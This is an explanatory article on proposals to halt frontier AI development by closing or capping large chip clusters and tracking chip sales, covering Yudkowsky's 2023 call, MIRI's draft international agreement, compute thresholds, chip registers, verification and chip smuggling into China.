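# Shutting down large AI chip clusters and tracking chip sales: methods, legal basis and surveillance costs

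## What is the proposal, and why does it target chips?

Companies train the most capable AI models on large clusters of specialised chips. Some people who fear that such models could cause a catastrophe want governments to stop their development by controlling the chips it depends on. Governments would close or cap the large clusters and track every chip sold so that nobody could secretly build another.

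The best-known statement of the idea is Eliezer Yudkowsky's article "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down", which TIME published in March 2023. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He asked governments to shut down all the large clusters where companies refine their most powerful models and to cap the computing power anyone may use to train one. The cap would fall over the years as training methods became more efficient. He also asked them to "track all GPUs sold" (GPUs are the most common kind of AI chip). The halt would be worldwide and indefinite, with no exemption for governments or armed forces. He was open to an exception for systems trained only on biological data, but would drop it if it complicated matters. He wanted states to be willing to bomb a data centre that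 defied the ban.

Yudkowsky was responding to an open letter that had just asked for a six-month pause, which he thought was far too short. By his count, AI research had taken more than sixty years to get from its first ideas to the systems of 2023, and making a superhuman system safe enough not to kill everyone could take at least half that long. He argued that this work has to succeed on the first try, because nobody would survive a real failure to learn from it, as researchers do in other sciences. Other researchers dispute how large the danger is, but his account of it helps explain why his remedy is so severe. If a system could kill everyone no matter which country built it, a halt with exceptions would not remove the danger.

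### Chips, clusters and training runs

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, the developer's computers find these numbers by repeatedly feeding the model data, measuring the error in its outputs, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error. Inference means running the finished model for its users. Both consist of arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers.

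An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of these operations at the same time. The H100, made by the American company Nvidia and commonly used as a yardstick, can do at most about 10^15 (a 1 followed by fifteen zeros) per second in the number format usual for training. The largest training run on record, according to the research institute Epoch AI, took about 5×10^26 FLOP and produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. A single H100 would need about 16,000 years to do that many operations. Developers therefore join many thousands of chips into a cluster, with fast links between them because the chips must keep exchanging partial results as they work.

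Training runs in 2026 may well have been larger. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their day, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. But developers often don't disclose how much they use, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative noted in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025).

The buildings are easier to measure. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic as the largest in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest by computing capacity and rates a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 7% of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts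 the Huawei site at 81,000 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one H100), which implies roughly 1.2 million for Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that the leading data centres had 100,000 in mid-2024. These are outsiders' estimates, and Epoch AI expects its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values about 80% of the time.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) noted that most AI computing capacity goes to inference rather than training, although one copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI accounted for 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced developers together for probably less than half. Closing every large cluster would therefore shut down a lot besides frontier training, including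 services that people already use.

### Why hardware is the point of control

Sastry and eighteen colleagues from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes make the standard case for governing AI through its chips. They say that computing hardware can be detected and measured, that people can be denied access to it, and that its supply chain is concentrated.

A large chip cluster is detectable because it fills a data centre, draws tens or hundreds of megawatts, sheds heat through visible cooling plant, and needs permits and a grid connection. Epoch AI's work is decent evidence for this. Using satellite images, permit files and company statements, the research group, which has no legal powers, had by September 2026 covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. The missing 56% suggests that some capacity is hard to find, though part of the gap is deliberate, since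 Epoch AI concentrates on sites of roughly 100 megawatts and up. Sastry and colleagues add that an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding the building does not reveal what the chips are computing.

Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. A chip in use by one user is also unavailable to others. Quantifiability means that officials can count chips, and each type has a known speed, memory and communication bandwidth. A law can therefore set a numerical threshold and inspectors can check a building against it, whereas researchers' skill can't be measured this way.

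Tracking chip sales looks feasible because a few companies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, printing the circuits onto silicon with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty relies on the same bottlenecks and adds another, high-bandwidth memory. Design is the least secure of these bottlenecks. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs at over 90%, but Epoch AI's database of chip sales, which The Decoder described in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), also covers chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Tracking only Nvidia's sales would miss the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Huawei's own processors.

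The other ingredients of AI lack most of these properties. Training data, algorithms and finished weights are information, and copying them costs almost nothing. Once a researcher has posted a method online, deleting the original does not remove the copies people have downloaded. In the 1970s the United States government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Sastry and colleagues rate the ingredients and the resulting model as follows.

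| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply chain concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but the row for the trained model explains much of the interest in training. Few organisations can make a frontier model, hence the "high" in the last column. Once the model is trained, control weakens quickly. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers until it publishes them or a thief takes them. From then on, anyone with a modest number of chips can run a copy that regulators have little hope of finding. Training is the stage when the activity is still large enough to detect. Sastry and colleagues conclude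 that rules on the use of AI alone cannot guard against the worst risks, and note that a model could do harm inside the company that built it before any release.

All this supports the claim that governments could control AI chips, but it does not show that they should close the clusters. Sastry and colleagues do not argue for closure. They disagree among themselves about which measures would be desirable, and they recommend leaving small-scale computing alone.

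### From reporting to destruction

The mildest measures only gather information and don't restrict what developers can train. A government can require developers and compute providers, the companies that rent out computing capacity, to report training runs above a certain size. A chip register goes further by recording which AI chips exist, who holds them and where. The register would be large, since The Decoder's report put the world total above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026.

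A compute cap limits how many FLOP can be used to train an AI system. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed prohibiting systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulating those between 10^21 and 10^24. MIRI counted about thirty models above 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4, so this cap would be well below what companies have already used. A cap can also be physical. Sastry and colleagues describe limiting the links between chips so that a buyer couldn't connect enough of them for a very large training run.

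Under a cap, the big clusters can stay open for inference and smaller training runs. Yudkowsky's article proposes closing them. MIRI's draft falls between these two positions. It would require clusters above a low size limit to move into a few declared facilities under international monitoring. A facility would have to shut down if inspectors could not verify what its chips were doing.

Destroying chips is the most drastic option. A government can reopen a cluster it has closed, but to replace destroyed chips it must get new ones from the same few factories. MIRI's draft agreement provides for international oversight when states destroy chips, and a state that broke the agreement might have to give up hardware. A state would have to give twelve months' notice before withdrawing, and during that time the other parties could act to ensure it did not keep the means to build a superintelligence.

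### Why a cap needs monitors

Breaking a compute cap is hard to detect from outside. A data center full of AI chips looks much the same from above whether it is serving a chatbot or training a model ten times the legal size. Sastry and colleagues point out that courts can punish a violation only if somebody knows it happened. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals against extinction risk, accepts that even a cap within one country would require the government to monitor advanced AI development.

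Verification matters even more between rival states. MIRI calls the race a coordination problem. No state gains from a superhuman machine that escapes control, but every state gains from more capable AI and fears falling behind. If two governments promise to stop at 10^24 FLOP and neither can check the other, each has to consider that the other may be continuing in secret. A government that keeps its promise would then lose ground. Both therefore have a reason to cheat, or at least to keep a cluster in reserve, and little reason to accept the cap in the first place.

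Inspectors first need sales records to establish how many chips exist and who has them, because an unrecorded chip can go into a secret cluster. They must also know what the recorded chips are doing, since a declared cluster can train a forbidden model on the same hardware it uses to serve customers.

They would also have to do it quickly. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated how many such runs the largest data centre in December 2025 could complete in a month. GPT-4 took more than 10^25 FLOP, so twenty runs would take more than 2×10^26, and at that rate the data centre would use up Miotti's entire allowance in under four hours. Annual inspections would be useless against that. Large clusters would need either constant monitoring or a physical limit on what they can do. Whistleblowers can help, and both Miotti's draft and MIRI's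 protect them, but a government is unlikely to rely for its security on someone in a rival's laboratory coming forward.

### From an article to a draft treaty

Yudkowsky gave chip tracking one short sentence. *Taking control* (October 2023) proposed that the United States and the United Kingdom start with national caps and follow them with a treaty. Miotti's draft treaty came out the next month; *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) credits it to Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. It would take effect once two states ratified it. Its parties would report the size and location of their large concentrations of AI chips, under a procedure that also had to provide for detecting secret sites. The draft left how to detect them, and which agency would do it, to later negotiation.

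The draft provides for a review of the thresholds at least once a year, on the expectation that the limits will have to fall as algorithmic progress lets developers build dangerous systems with less computation. Its ban covers possession and use as well as development, so it would have outlawed GPT-4, which was already on sale. Miotti also defines a FLOP too narrowly, as an operation on 32-bit numbers. Developers increasingly train with shorter, less precise numbers, so the cap, read literally, would miss most of the arithmetic in such a run.

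*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, supplies many of the missing mechanisms. It drafts a fifteen-article agreement that would begin with the United States and China and that other countries could join later. The draft keeps the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. A new technical body would monitor chip production, approve sales and transfers, and oversee the declared facilities, and the parties could demand short-notice visits to suspected sites, known as challenge inspections. The agreement would also restrict research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, because advances in either would let a smaller and less visible cluster do the forbidden work.

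MIRI acknowledges the common objection that states lack the political will for such an agreement in 2026, but replies that a crisis, public pressure or better-informed policymakers could change that quickly. It does not expect governments to adopt the draft without first taking smaller steps. It suggests that the United States and China begin by jointly promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, while each starts to track the chips on its own territory.

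## Which clusters would be shut down, and what could keep running?

Yudkowsky's article did not say how large a cluster must be for governments to close it. MIRI's draft agreement does include numbers, but it would ban large training runs and would not require any cluster to close merely because of its size. A data centre with a million AI chips could keep serving a chatbot as long as inspectors could confirm that nobody was using the chips for forbidden training.

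### The limits on training

Article IV of the draft forbids any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training ordinarily means the later stages of training, when a developer teaches a model to follow instructions or reason through problems, but the draft also counts any further training of a model that existed when the agreement took effect. Developers have published the weights of many such models. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from running these models, but think governments can still stop people from making large changes to them.

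Developers would have to report any training run above 10^22 FLOP before starting it. Below that level, anyone could train a model without telling the authorities.

These limits are easier to picture as time on actual hardware. An H100 can do about 2×10^15 operations per second in FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits. That is twice its speed with 16-bit numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they manage half their top speed (50% utilisation, in the jargon). Sixteen H100s would then do about 1.6×10^16 operations per second, or 1.4×10^21 per day, and would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22. The same sum for the other limits, and for a cluster of 100,000 chips, gives these times:

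| Computation | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Developers must report larger runs | 7.3 days | 100 seconds |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on larger post-training runs | 73 days | 17 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all larger runs | 2 years | 2.8 hours |

Sixteen H100s is also the most an owner could keep together outside the monitored facilities, so the third column shows what a cheater could do unobserved. Scher and colleagues argue that illegal training on so few chips would be infeasibly slow. That seems right for training from scratch, since few people would wait two years for a model that was unremarkable in 2025. The argument is less convincing for post-training, because the same chips would pass the limit in about ten weeks.

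The draft counts either the raw number of operations in the format the developer used or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. An FP8 run therefore counts in full, unlike under Miotti's treaty.

Many existing models are over the limit of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models exceeded it by mid-2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3×10^24 FLOP to train DeepSeek-V3 and about 4×10^24 for DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI used about 5×10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, whose weights it has published. Scher and colleagues describe the limit as slightly below what it took to train models near the state of the art, which is fair for these three models but understates the gap to the largest training runs. GPT-4 took more than ten times the permitted amount in 2023, and Grok 4 took about 500 times as much.

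The limit is this low because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before the result is dangerous. Setting it too low would deprive the world of some useful models, while setting it too high could, on MIRI's view of the risk, lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues expect models below 10^24 FLOP to be safe with 2025 algorithms, and they wanted some margin in case algorithms improve. They still ask readers to treat all the numbers as guesses. The version of the paper published in July 2026, in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's conference, keeps the limits of 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP and the 16-chip line. MIRI's May 2026 summary also repeats the post-training limit.

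### Is computation the right thing to measure?

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that a fixed compute threshold is a poor guide to which models are dangerous, because the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

Some evidence for this comes from Scher and colleagues themselves, who cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about seven. Two training runs of the same size can therefore produce models of very different ability. Developers have also learned to get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it replies, an approach that OpenAI's o-series models made prominent. That extra computation is inference, so it doesn't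 count toward any limit on training. The draft also doesn't count improvements that leave a model's weights unchanged, such as better prompts.

The measure can also cover harmless work. A company might need a very large run to build a system that drives cars or reads medical scans, and nobody expects such a system to take over the world. The draft lets the technical body make exceptions for specialised systems like these.

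Supporters of compute limits reply that a regulator has little else to go on before a training run begins. Inspectors can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, and Scher and colleagues point out that researchers can't reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. Testing the model afterwards may be too late to prevent theft or harm. But a developer knows roughly how much computation a planned run will use, because it has to set aside the chips. Arms control has relied on crude measures before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 counted warships by tonnage, and the SALT I treaty of 1972 froze the number of missile launchers.

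This is a good reason for the rule to use computation, but it does not show that 10^24 is the right number, or that a model just under the line is safe. Scher and colleagues seem to know this, since their draft also restricts research into more efficient training. The technical body could test models trained below the ban and lower the limits if the results were worrying. Its director-general could make an urgent change at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, approved it.

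The remaining part of Hooker's objection is mostly about inference. A limit on training won't stop someone who finds a way to make an existing model dangerous by running it differently.

### Permission or notification?

The draft is less clear about whether runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and would have to hand over its training code and an estimate of the computation and give inspectors supervised access to the training data. Article IV also requires inspectors to approve the run before it starts, and according to MIRI's summary, both American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it. But in their notes on the article, Scher and colleagues say developers would report runs in this range without needing approval.

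If approval is necessary, a start-up in California could not train a medium-sized model until a Chinese official agreed, and either government could hold up the other's companies by withholding consent. If reporting is enough, the start-up could file its papers and begin, and the technical body would step in only if it had concerns. Negotiators would have to decide early between approval and reporting, because universities and small companies are more likely to train models in this band than above it, and a training run on sixteen H100s enters the band after a week.

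An earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. That draft offers a compromise in which approval is automatic if the inspecting agency does not respond within thirty days. The agency can extend the period as often as it likes, though a government can appeal against excessive delay.

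### Where the chips would go

Article V applies to every covered cluster, meaning any above 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Few individuals own anything close to that. One H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so someone with several gaming computers would still be well below the threshold.

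A business could easily exceed the limit. H100s often come in servers of eight, so two servers are exactly at the limit and a third in the same building exceeds it. A single GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized Nvidia system with 72 AI chips, is over the limit on its own. The limit is also twice the one Yudkowsky and Soares call clearly safe in their book, although the notes to the *Tentative Draft* say the higher figure is probably still safe for some time.

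An owner could try to escape the rule by splitting a cluster into pieces. Ten sites with sixteen H100s each could together reach 10^24 FLOP in about ten weeks, if the slow connections between them caused no delay. The draft therefore treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, or if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. Chips working together on one task also count as one cluster, however slow the link. The draft also bars owners from rotating chips among sites to avoid monitoring.

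The November 2025 paper adds a memory limit that the *Tentative Draft* lacked. A group of chips counts as a covered cluster if it has more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes), even if it is slower. The limit is meant to hinder secret training across many sites. In one common method, each site holds a full copy of the model and exchanges updates with the others only occasionally, so the memory at each site restricts how large the model can be.

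Governments would have 120 days to find every covered cluster in their territory, list it in a chip register and move it into a declared facility. Inspectors should be able to reach each facility within about twelve hours of landing at an international airport. The facilities should contain as little other computing equipment as possible, since AI chips are easier to monitor when they aren't mixed with ordinary servers. START I, the 1991 US-Soviet nuclear arms treaty, kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites for a similar reason.

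A large data centre could stay where it is, under the same owner. Smaller clusters might have to move. A laboratory with 24 H100s in its basement might have to ship them to a larger data centre and use them over the internet, though it would still own them. Scher and colleagues do not think this is too great a burden, because customers of cloud companies already work this way. But those customers chose the arrangement. A hospital that bought its own machines to keep patient records in the building would lose that protection if the machines had to move.

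The deadline also looks optimistic. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate the large data centres in days or weeks, but they acknowledge that moving chips held elsewhere could take longer, because someone may first have to build space for them. They would prefer not to move chips at all, but they think the security features of current chips are too weak for remote monitoring, so the only feasible options are to consolidate the chips or destroy them.

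### What could keep running

Most of what people use AI for in 2026 could continue. Companies could run the models they already had, including models trained far above the new limits, and sell access to them. Researchers could train small models freely, and the draft allows for specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Factories could keep making AI chips under supervision, and sales within the member countries would normally be approved.

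Ordinary scientific computing could continue too, though some of it would be inspected. The *Tentative Draft* gives "every supercomputer" as an example of a covered cluster, which would include machines that forecast the weather or simulate nuclear weapons. Under the draft, inspectors would treat clusters differently depending on how likely they are to do AI work and how sensitive they are for national security. Governments would presumably insist on a distinction like this before letting foreign inspectors into a weapons laboratory.

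The big commercial models would hardly improve, however. A developer could use at most 10^23 FLOP on a run that updates an existing model, which is one five-thousandth of what xAI used for Grok 4. That would allow some corrections and new features, but not the next generation of models. MIRI sees this as the purpose of the agreement, but a company that had built a data centre to train that next generation would lose heavily even if the data centre stayed open.

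The permission to keep running old models covers whatever exists on the day the agreement takes effect, so each year of delay adds more capable models to the permitted list. Scher and colleagues say the halt must come before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running. After that, governments would have to control inference as well, which would take more invasive measures. If the models of late 2026 are already close to that point, the draft's limits may not be enough.

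Everything above also depends on whether inspectors can tell permitted work from forbidden work. If they can't do this reliably, Article VII, which requires operators to switch off unverified chips, could close most of the world's large clusters, which would be much closer to what Yudkowsky asked for.

### How many sites would this cover?

The threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is extremely low compared with the clusters that train frontier models. Colossus 2, for example, is about 75,000 times larger. The rules would cover nearly all the world's data-centre chips. This is intentional, because Scher and colleagues want the vast majority of AI chips in monitored facilities.

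The number of sites is harder to estimate. Epoch AI lists 86 large sites, which held an estimated 44% of the world's capacity in September 2026. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. If 56% of that capacity was elsewhere, the remaining sites held about 8.4 million. There would be about 840 of these sites if they averaged 10,000 H100-equivalents each, and about 8,400 if they averaged 1,000. Both averages are assumptions, and the total has grown since January, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate of between a thousand and ten thousand sites before any consolidation.

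The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors a little over 700 declared nuclear facilities. The new inspectorate would have about as many sites to monitor under the lower estimate and more than ten times as many under the higher one, which helps explain why the draft lets the technical body order countries to move their chips to fewer sites. Inspectors at fewer than a hundred sites could watch almost half the world's capacity, while thousands of small sites might account for a few per cent of it.

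### More severe options

A critic from the other side might say the draft leaves too much hardware intact. The chips would still exist, so a government that decided to break the agreement could expel the inspectors and start training the same day. With 100,000 H100s, it could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two months, on the same assumptions as before. Other countries would have only that long to notice, agree on a response and carry it out. Arms-control specialists call this interval the breakout time.

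Powering off every large cluster would delay a violator slightly, because the machines would have to be restarted. The main reason for the measure is that it would make checking much easier, since inspectors would notice any activity without having to work out what the chips were doing. However, it would also stop all the services that run on the chips.

Scher and colleagues consider a ban on making new AI chips in case governments cannot monitor the factories or prevent smuggling. A ban would leave no new chips to smuggle, but inspectors would still have to visit the factories to check that they were making only other kinds of chips. The draft lets production continue because the world would otherwise lose the permitted uses of new chips. A ban on production alone would not affect the millions of chips already in use, although these would wear out or become obsolete over several years.

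Destroying the chips and closing the factories would delay a violator the most. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to restore its capacity, compared with weeks or months if its clusters were intact. They still chose the milder plan because they believe that strong verification, backed by governments willing to enforce the rules, would be enough to stop a violator, and because they want to preserve the safe uses of existing models.

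The essay *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* argues that governments should go further and get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, buying out the companies and paying people to hand in stray chips. The main reason it gives is to limit surveillance. As dangerous AI becomes cheaper to build, the essay argues, frightened governments will watch more and more people to make sure nobody is building it. If the hardware were gone, they would have much less to watch. They might still have to keep track of people who used to work in the chip industry, but according to the essay, this would fall far short of mass surveillance.

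This is a serious argument, because it suggests that the harshest treatment of hardware might intrude least on privacy. It works only if governments get nearly all the chips, though, and the author accepts that any such effort will miss some. The essay also claims that consumers would give up little besides AI, because phones and laptops have not improved much lately. But people would still need to replace the ones they have, and Scher and colleagues note that some of the processes used for AI chips also produce smartphone chips. Governments would have to keep older factories open, or build new ones, and then make sure that none of them made AI chips.

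## How would AI chip sales be tracked?

A plan that leaves AI chips in existence works only if governments know where the chips are. Officials would have to trace chips already in use through old sales records and search for any missing from those records. New chips are easier to track because officials can count them at the factory and follow them from there.

### From the factory to the rack

Tracking would start with a count of the machines that make the chips. ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and it knows where they are because it maintains them after the sale. Governments can use those locations to identify which factories could make the most advanced processors, but counting only these machines would miss some production. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes processors for Huawei with older lithography machines, which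 are far more common.

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that TSMC made around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips. Most were made with versions of a single manufacturing process, which probably only two or three plants could run. Nvidia's newest chips use a later process, so any list of these plants needs regular updating.

A factory makes processors in batches on silicon discs called wafers. A standard wafer has room for about sixty H100-sized processors. If TSMC finished 10,000 wafers and 80% of the processors worked, it would have 480,000 good ones. Inspectors would need to see the other 120,000 too, because a dishonest manager could record working processors as scrap and sell them.

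Inspectors could also check the number of chips against the amount of memory delivered for them. Two or three companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor. Each H100 uses five stacks, so 480,000 H100s need 2.4 million. If the memory companies had delivered 3 million stacks for that model, inspectors would want to know where the other 600,000 went, since they would be enough for 120,000 more chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does similar accounting with uranium and plutonium.

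Contractors then package the processor and memory together, test the result and mount it in a server. After that the chip passes through many more hands. These are the records that companies would normally keep along the way:

| Stage | Main companies | Usual record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Sale and maintenance of each machine | ASML |
| Processor fabrication | TSMC | Wafers processed, processors that passed testing | TSMC and the chip's designer |
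| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Stacks delivered to each customer | The memory company |
| Packaging and testing | TSMC, specialist contractors | Finished chips and their identifiers | The contractor and the designer |
| Server assembly | Super Micro, Dell, Foxconn and others | Which chips went into which server | The assembler |
| Distribution and export | Many distributors and freight companies | Invoices, customs declarations, any export licence | The seller and government agencies |
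| Data centre | Cloud companies, AI developers, other owners | Equipment inventory, repair records | The operator |
| Resale | Brokers and private sellers | An invoice | Buyer and seller |
| Disposal | Recyclers | A certificate, if the owner asked for one | The recycler and the last owner |

A chip register could use some information that companies already have. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of American legislation, looked at a bill that would let the Commerce Department ask companies for this kind of information. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) concluded that the companies would have it readily available and that supplying it would cost them less than $214 million a year in total.

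The records get worse towards the bottom of the table, since a government can audit TSMC more easily than every broker in Southeast Asia. Sometimes the company that keeps the records is itself suspected of diverting chips. In March 2026 American prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro, a large server maker, for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

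### What MIRI's draft would add

Article VI of MIRI's draft agreement would put monitors in chip factories. They would track every new AI chip from fabrication through packaging and assembly until its owner installed it in a declared facility. A factory that could not be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. The monitoring methods and the exact definition of an AI chip would go into annexes that nobody has written yet.

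The 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles set a precedent for posting inspectors at factories. It let American and Soviet inspectors watch certain missile plants for thirteen years, and weigh and sometimes X-ray any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. A chip is much smaller than a missile and its function is harder to tell from the outside, so inspectors would have to look inside the package or read the design instead of relying on external measurements. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could still recognise current AI chips by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI.

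TSMC's location also causes a diplomatic problem. Most of the world's AI chips are made in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, so the two could hardly sign the same treaty. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent in nuclear inspections. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under an agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar agreement might work for chip factories, if China accepted it.

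Sales would then need authorisation from the new technical body, which would normally approve chip sales within and between member countries and refuse sales to anyone else. Sales of chipmaking equipment, even between two members, would need the agreement of the whole Executive Council, because a factory can turn out chips for much longer than the few years an AI chip lasts. Without this rule, a country could join, build up its own chip industry and leave. The Council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, allowing enough to replace old ones and expand approved uses a little.

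Article V deals with chips once they are in use. Each country would give the technical body a register of its covered clusters, listing the location, type and number of chips in each cluster, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers where these exist, and the equipment that links them together. The country would have to send an updated register at least every 90 days.

Suppose a cloud company in Ohio wants to sell a thousand used H100s to another in Texas. The United States would have to notify the technical body at least 14 days before the chips moved, and the body would have to approve the move. Inspectors could watch it. If the buyer were in Japan, both governments would also have to agree with the technical body on the route, who would have custody of the chips in transit, and how to confirm their arrival. In an emergency, such as a fire, the owner could move the chips first and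 the authorities could check afterwards.

A broken chip would stay on the register as if it still worked. The owner could remove it only by having it destroyed under supervision, using an approved method, and obtaining a certificate. Selling its parts would require special permission. Without these rules, an owner could report a thousand working chips as faulty and sell them to someone who wanted a secret cluster.

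Even an accurate register would be out of date much of the time, and a cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in less than ninety days. Scher and colleagues therefore rely on continuous monitoring inside the declared facilities to catch forbidden work. The register would give those monitors a list to check the racks against and make missing chips noticeable.

### Loose chips and gaming computers

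The draft is much less demanding about small groups of chips, which could stay outside the declared facilities. Article V requires only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and to notice when someone is assembling a new covered cluster. In their notes, Scher and colleagues apply this to sales of more than one H100-equivalent. They considered but rejected requiring owners to register all such chips. They expect few to remain unaccounted for once governments have catalogued the large clusters, and they hope whistleblowers would report anyone collecting them.

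Article VI would track the sale of every new AI chip and, read literally, would have monitors follow each one until it reaches a declared facility. That is hard to reconcile with Article V, which lets a laboratory keep up to sixteen H100s in its own building. The likely intention is for monitors to record the first sale of a new H100 and track it much less closely afterward, while chips sold before the agreement might never appear in any central record. Negotiators would have to make this clear. A dealer would notice an order for seventeen H100s, but a buyer who ordered one from each of seventeen dealers might go unnoticed unless someone compared the sales.

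Either way, the draft does not meet Yudkowsky's demand to track all GPUs sold, because the graphics cards in gaming computers fall below one H100-equivalent.

Including those cards would add mostly private individuals to a register of data-centre chips, whose buyers are mostly companies, universities and government agencies. Manufacturers ship tens of millions of graphics cards a year for desktop computers alone, so the register would gain more names in a few days than the one thousand to ten thousand sites estimated earlier for the whole world, excluding the largest ones. It would also need to track second-hand sales between strangers, or it would soon list the wrong owners.

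The benefit of tracking gaming computers would be small by comparison. Somebody would need roughly 50 to 160 of them to match sixteen H100s, and would have trouble making the connections between them fast enough to train a large model. Shops could catch most people who tried this by reporting unusually large orders, without recording the name of everyone who buys a gaming computer.

### How well paper records have worked

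The United States already requires exporters to get a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before sending advanced AI chips to China. Smuggling in violation of these rules is the best available evidence of how well paperwork controls where chips go.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025) describes how chips are usually smuggled into China. A company in Malaysia or another third country buys the chips legally, relabels them, sends them to China and then disappears. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 at a time, which go straight into a data centre.

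Export documents can all be correct when the chips ship, naming a real buyer at a real address. They become outdated when the chips are moved again, and the only people who know about the move have strong reasons not to report it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also has few staff to check on buyers abroad.

Nobody has a reliable total for smuggled chips, but some individual figures are large. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation which found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips secretly reached China in three months. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Super Micro indictment dates from the same month and may belong to the same case, so adding the two together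 could count the same chips twice. Since 2024, American authorities have also been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia customer, over suspected diversion. Megaspeed says it complies with the law.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any chip diversion. By October 2026 the company was instead calling it insignificant, "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relayed a report by MIT Technology Review.

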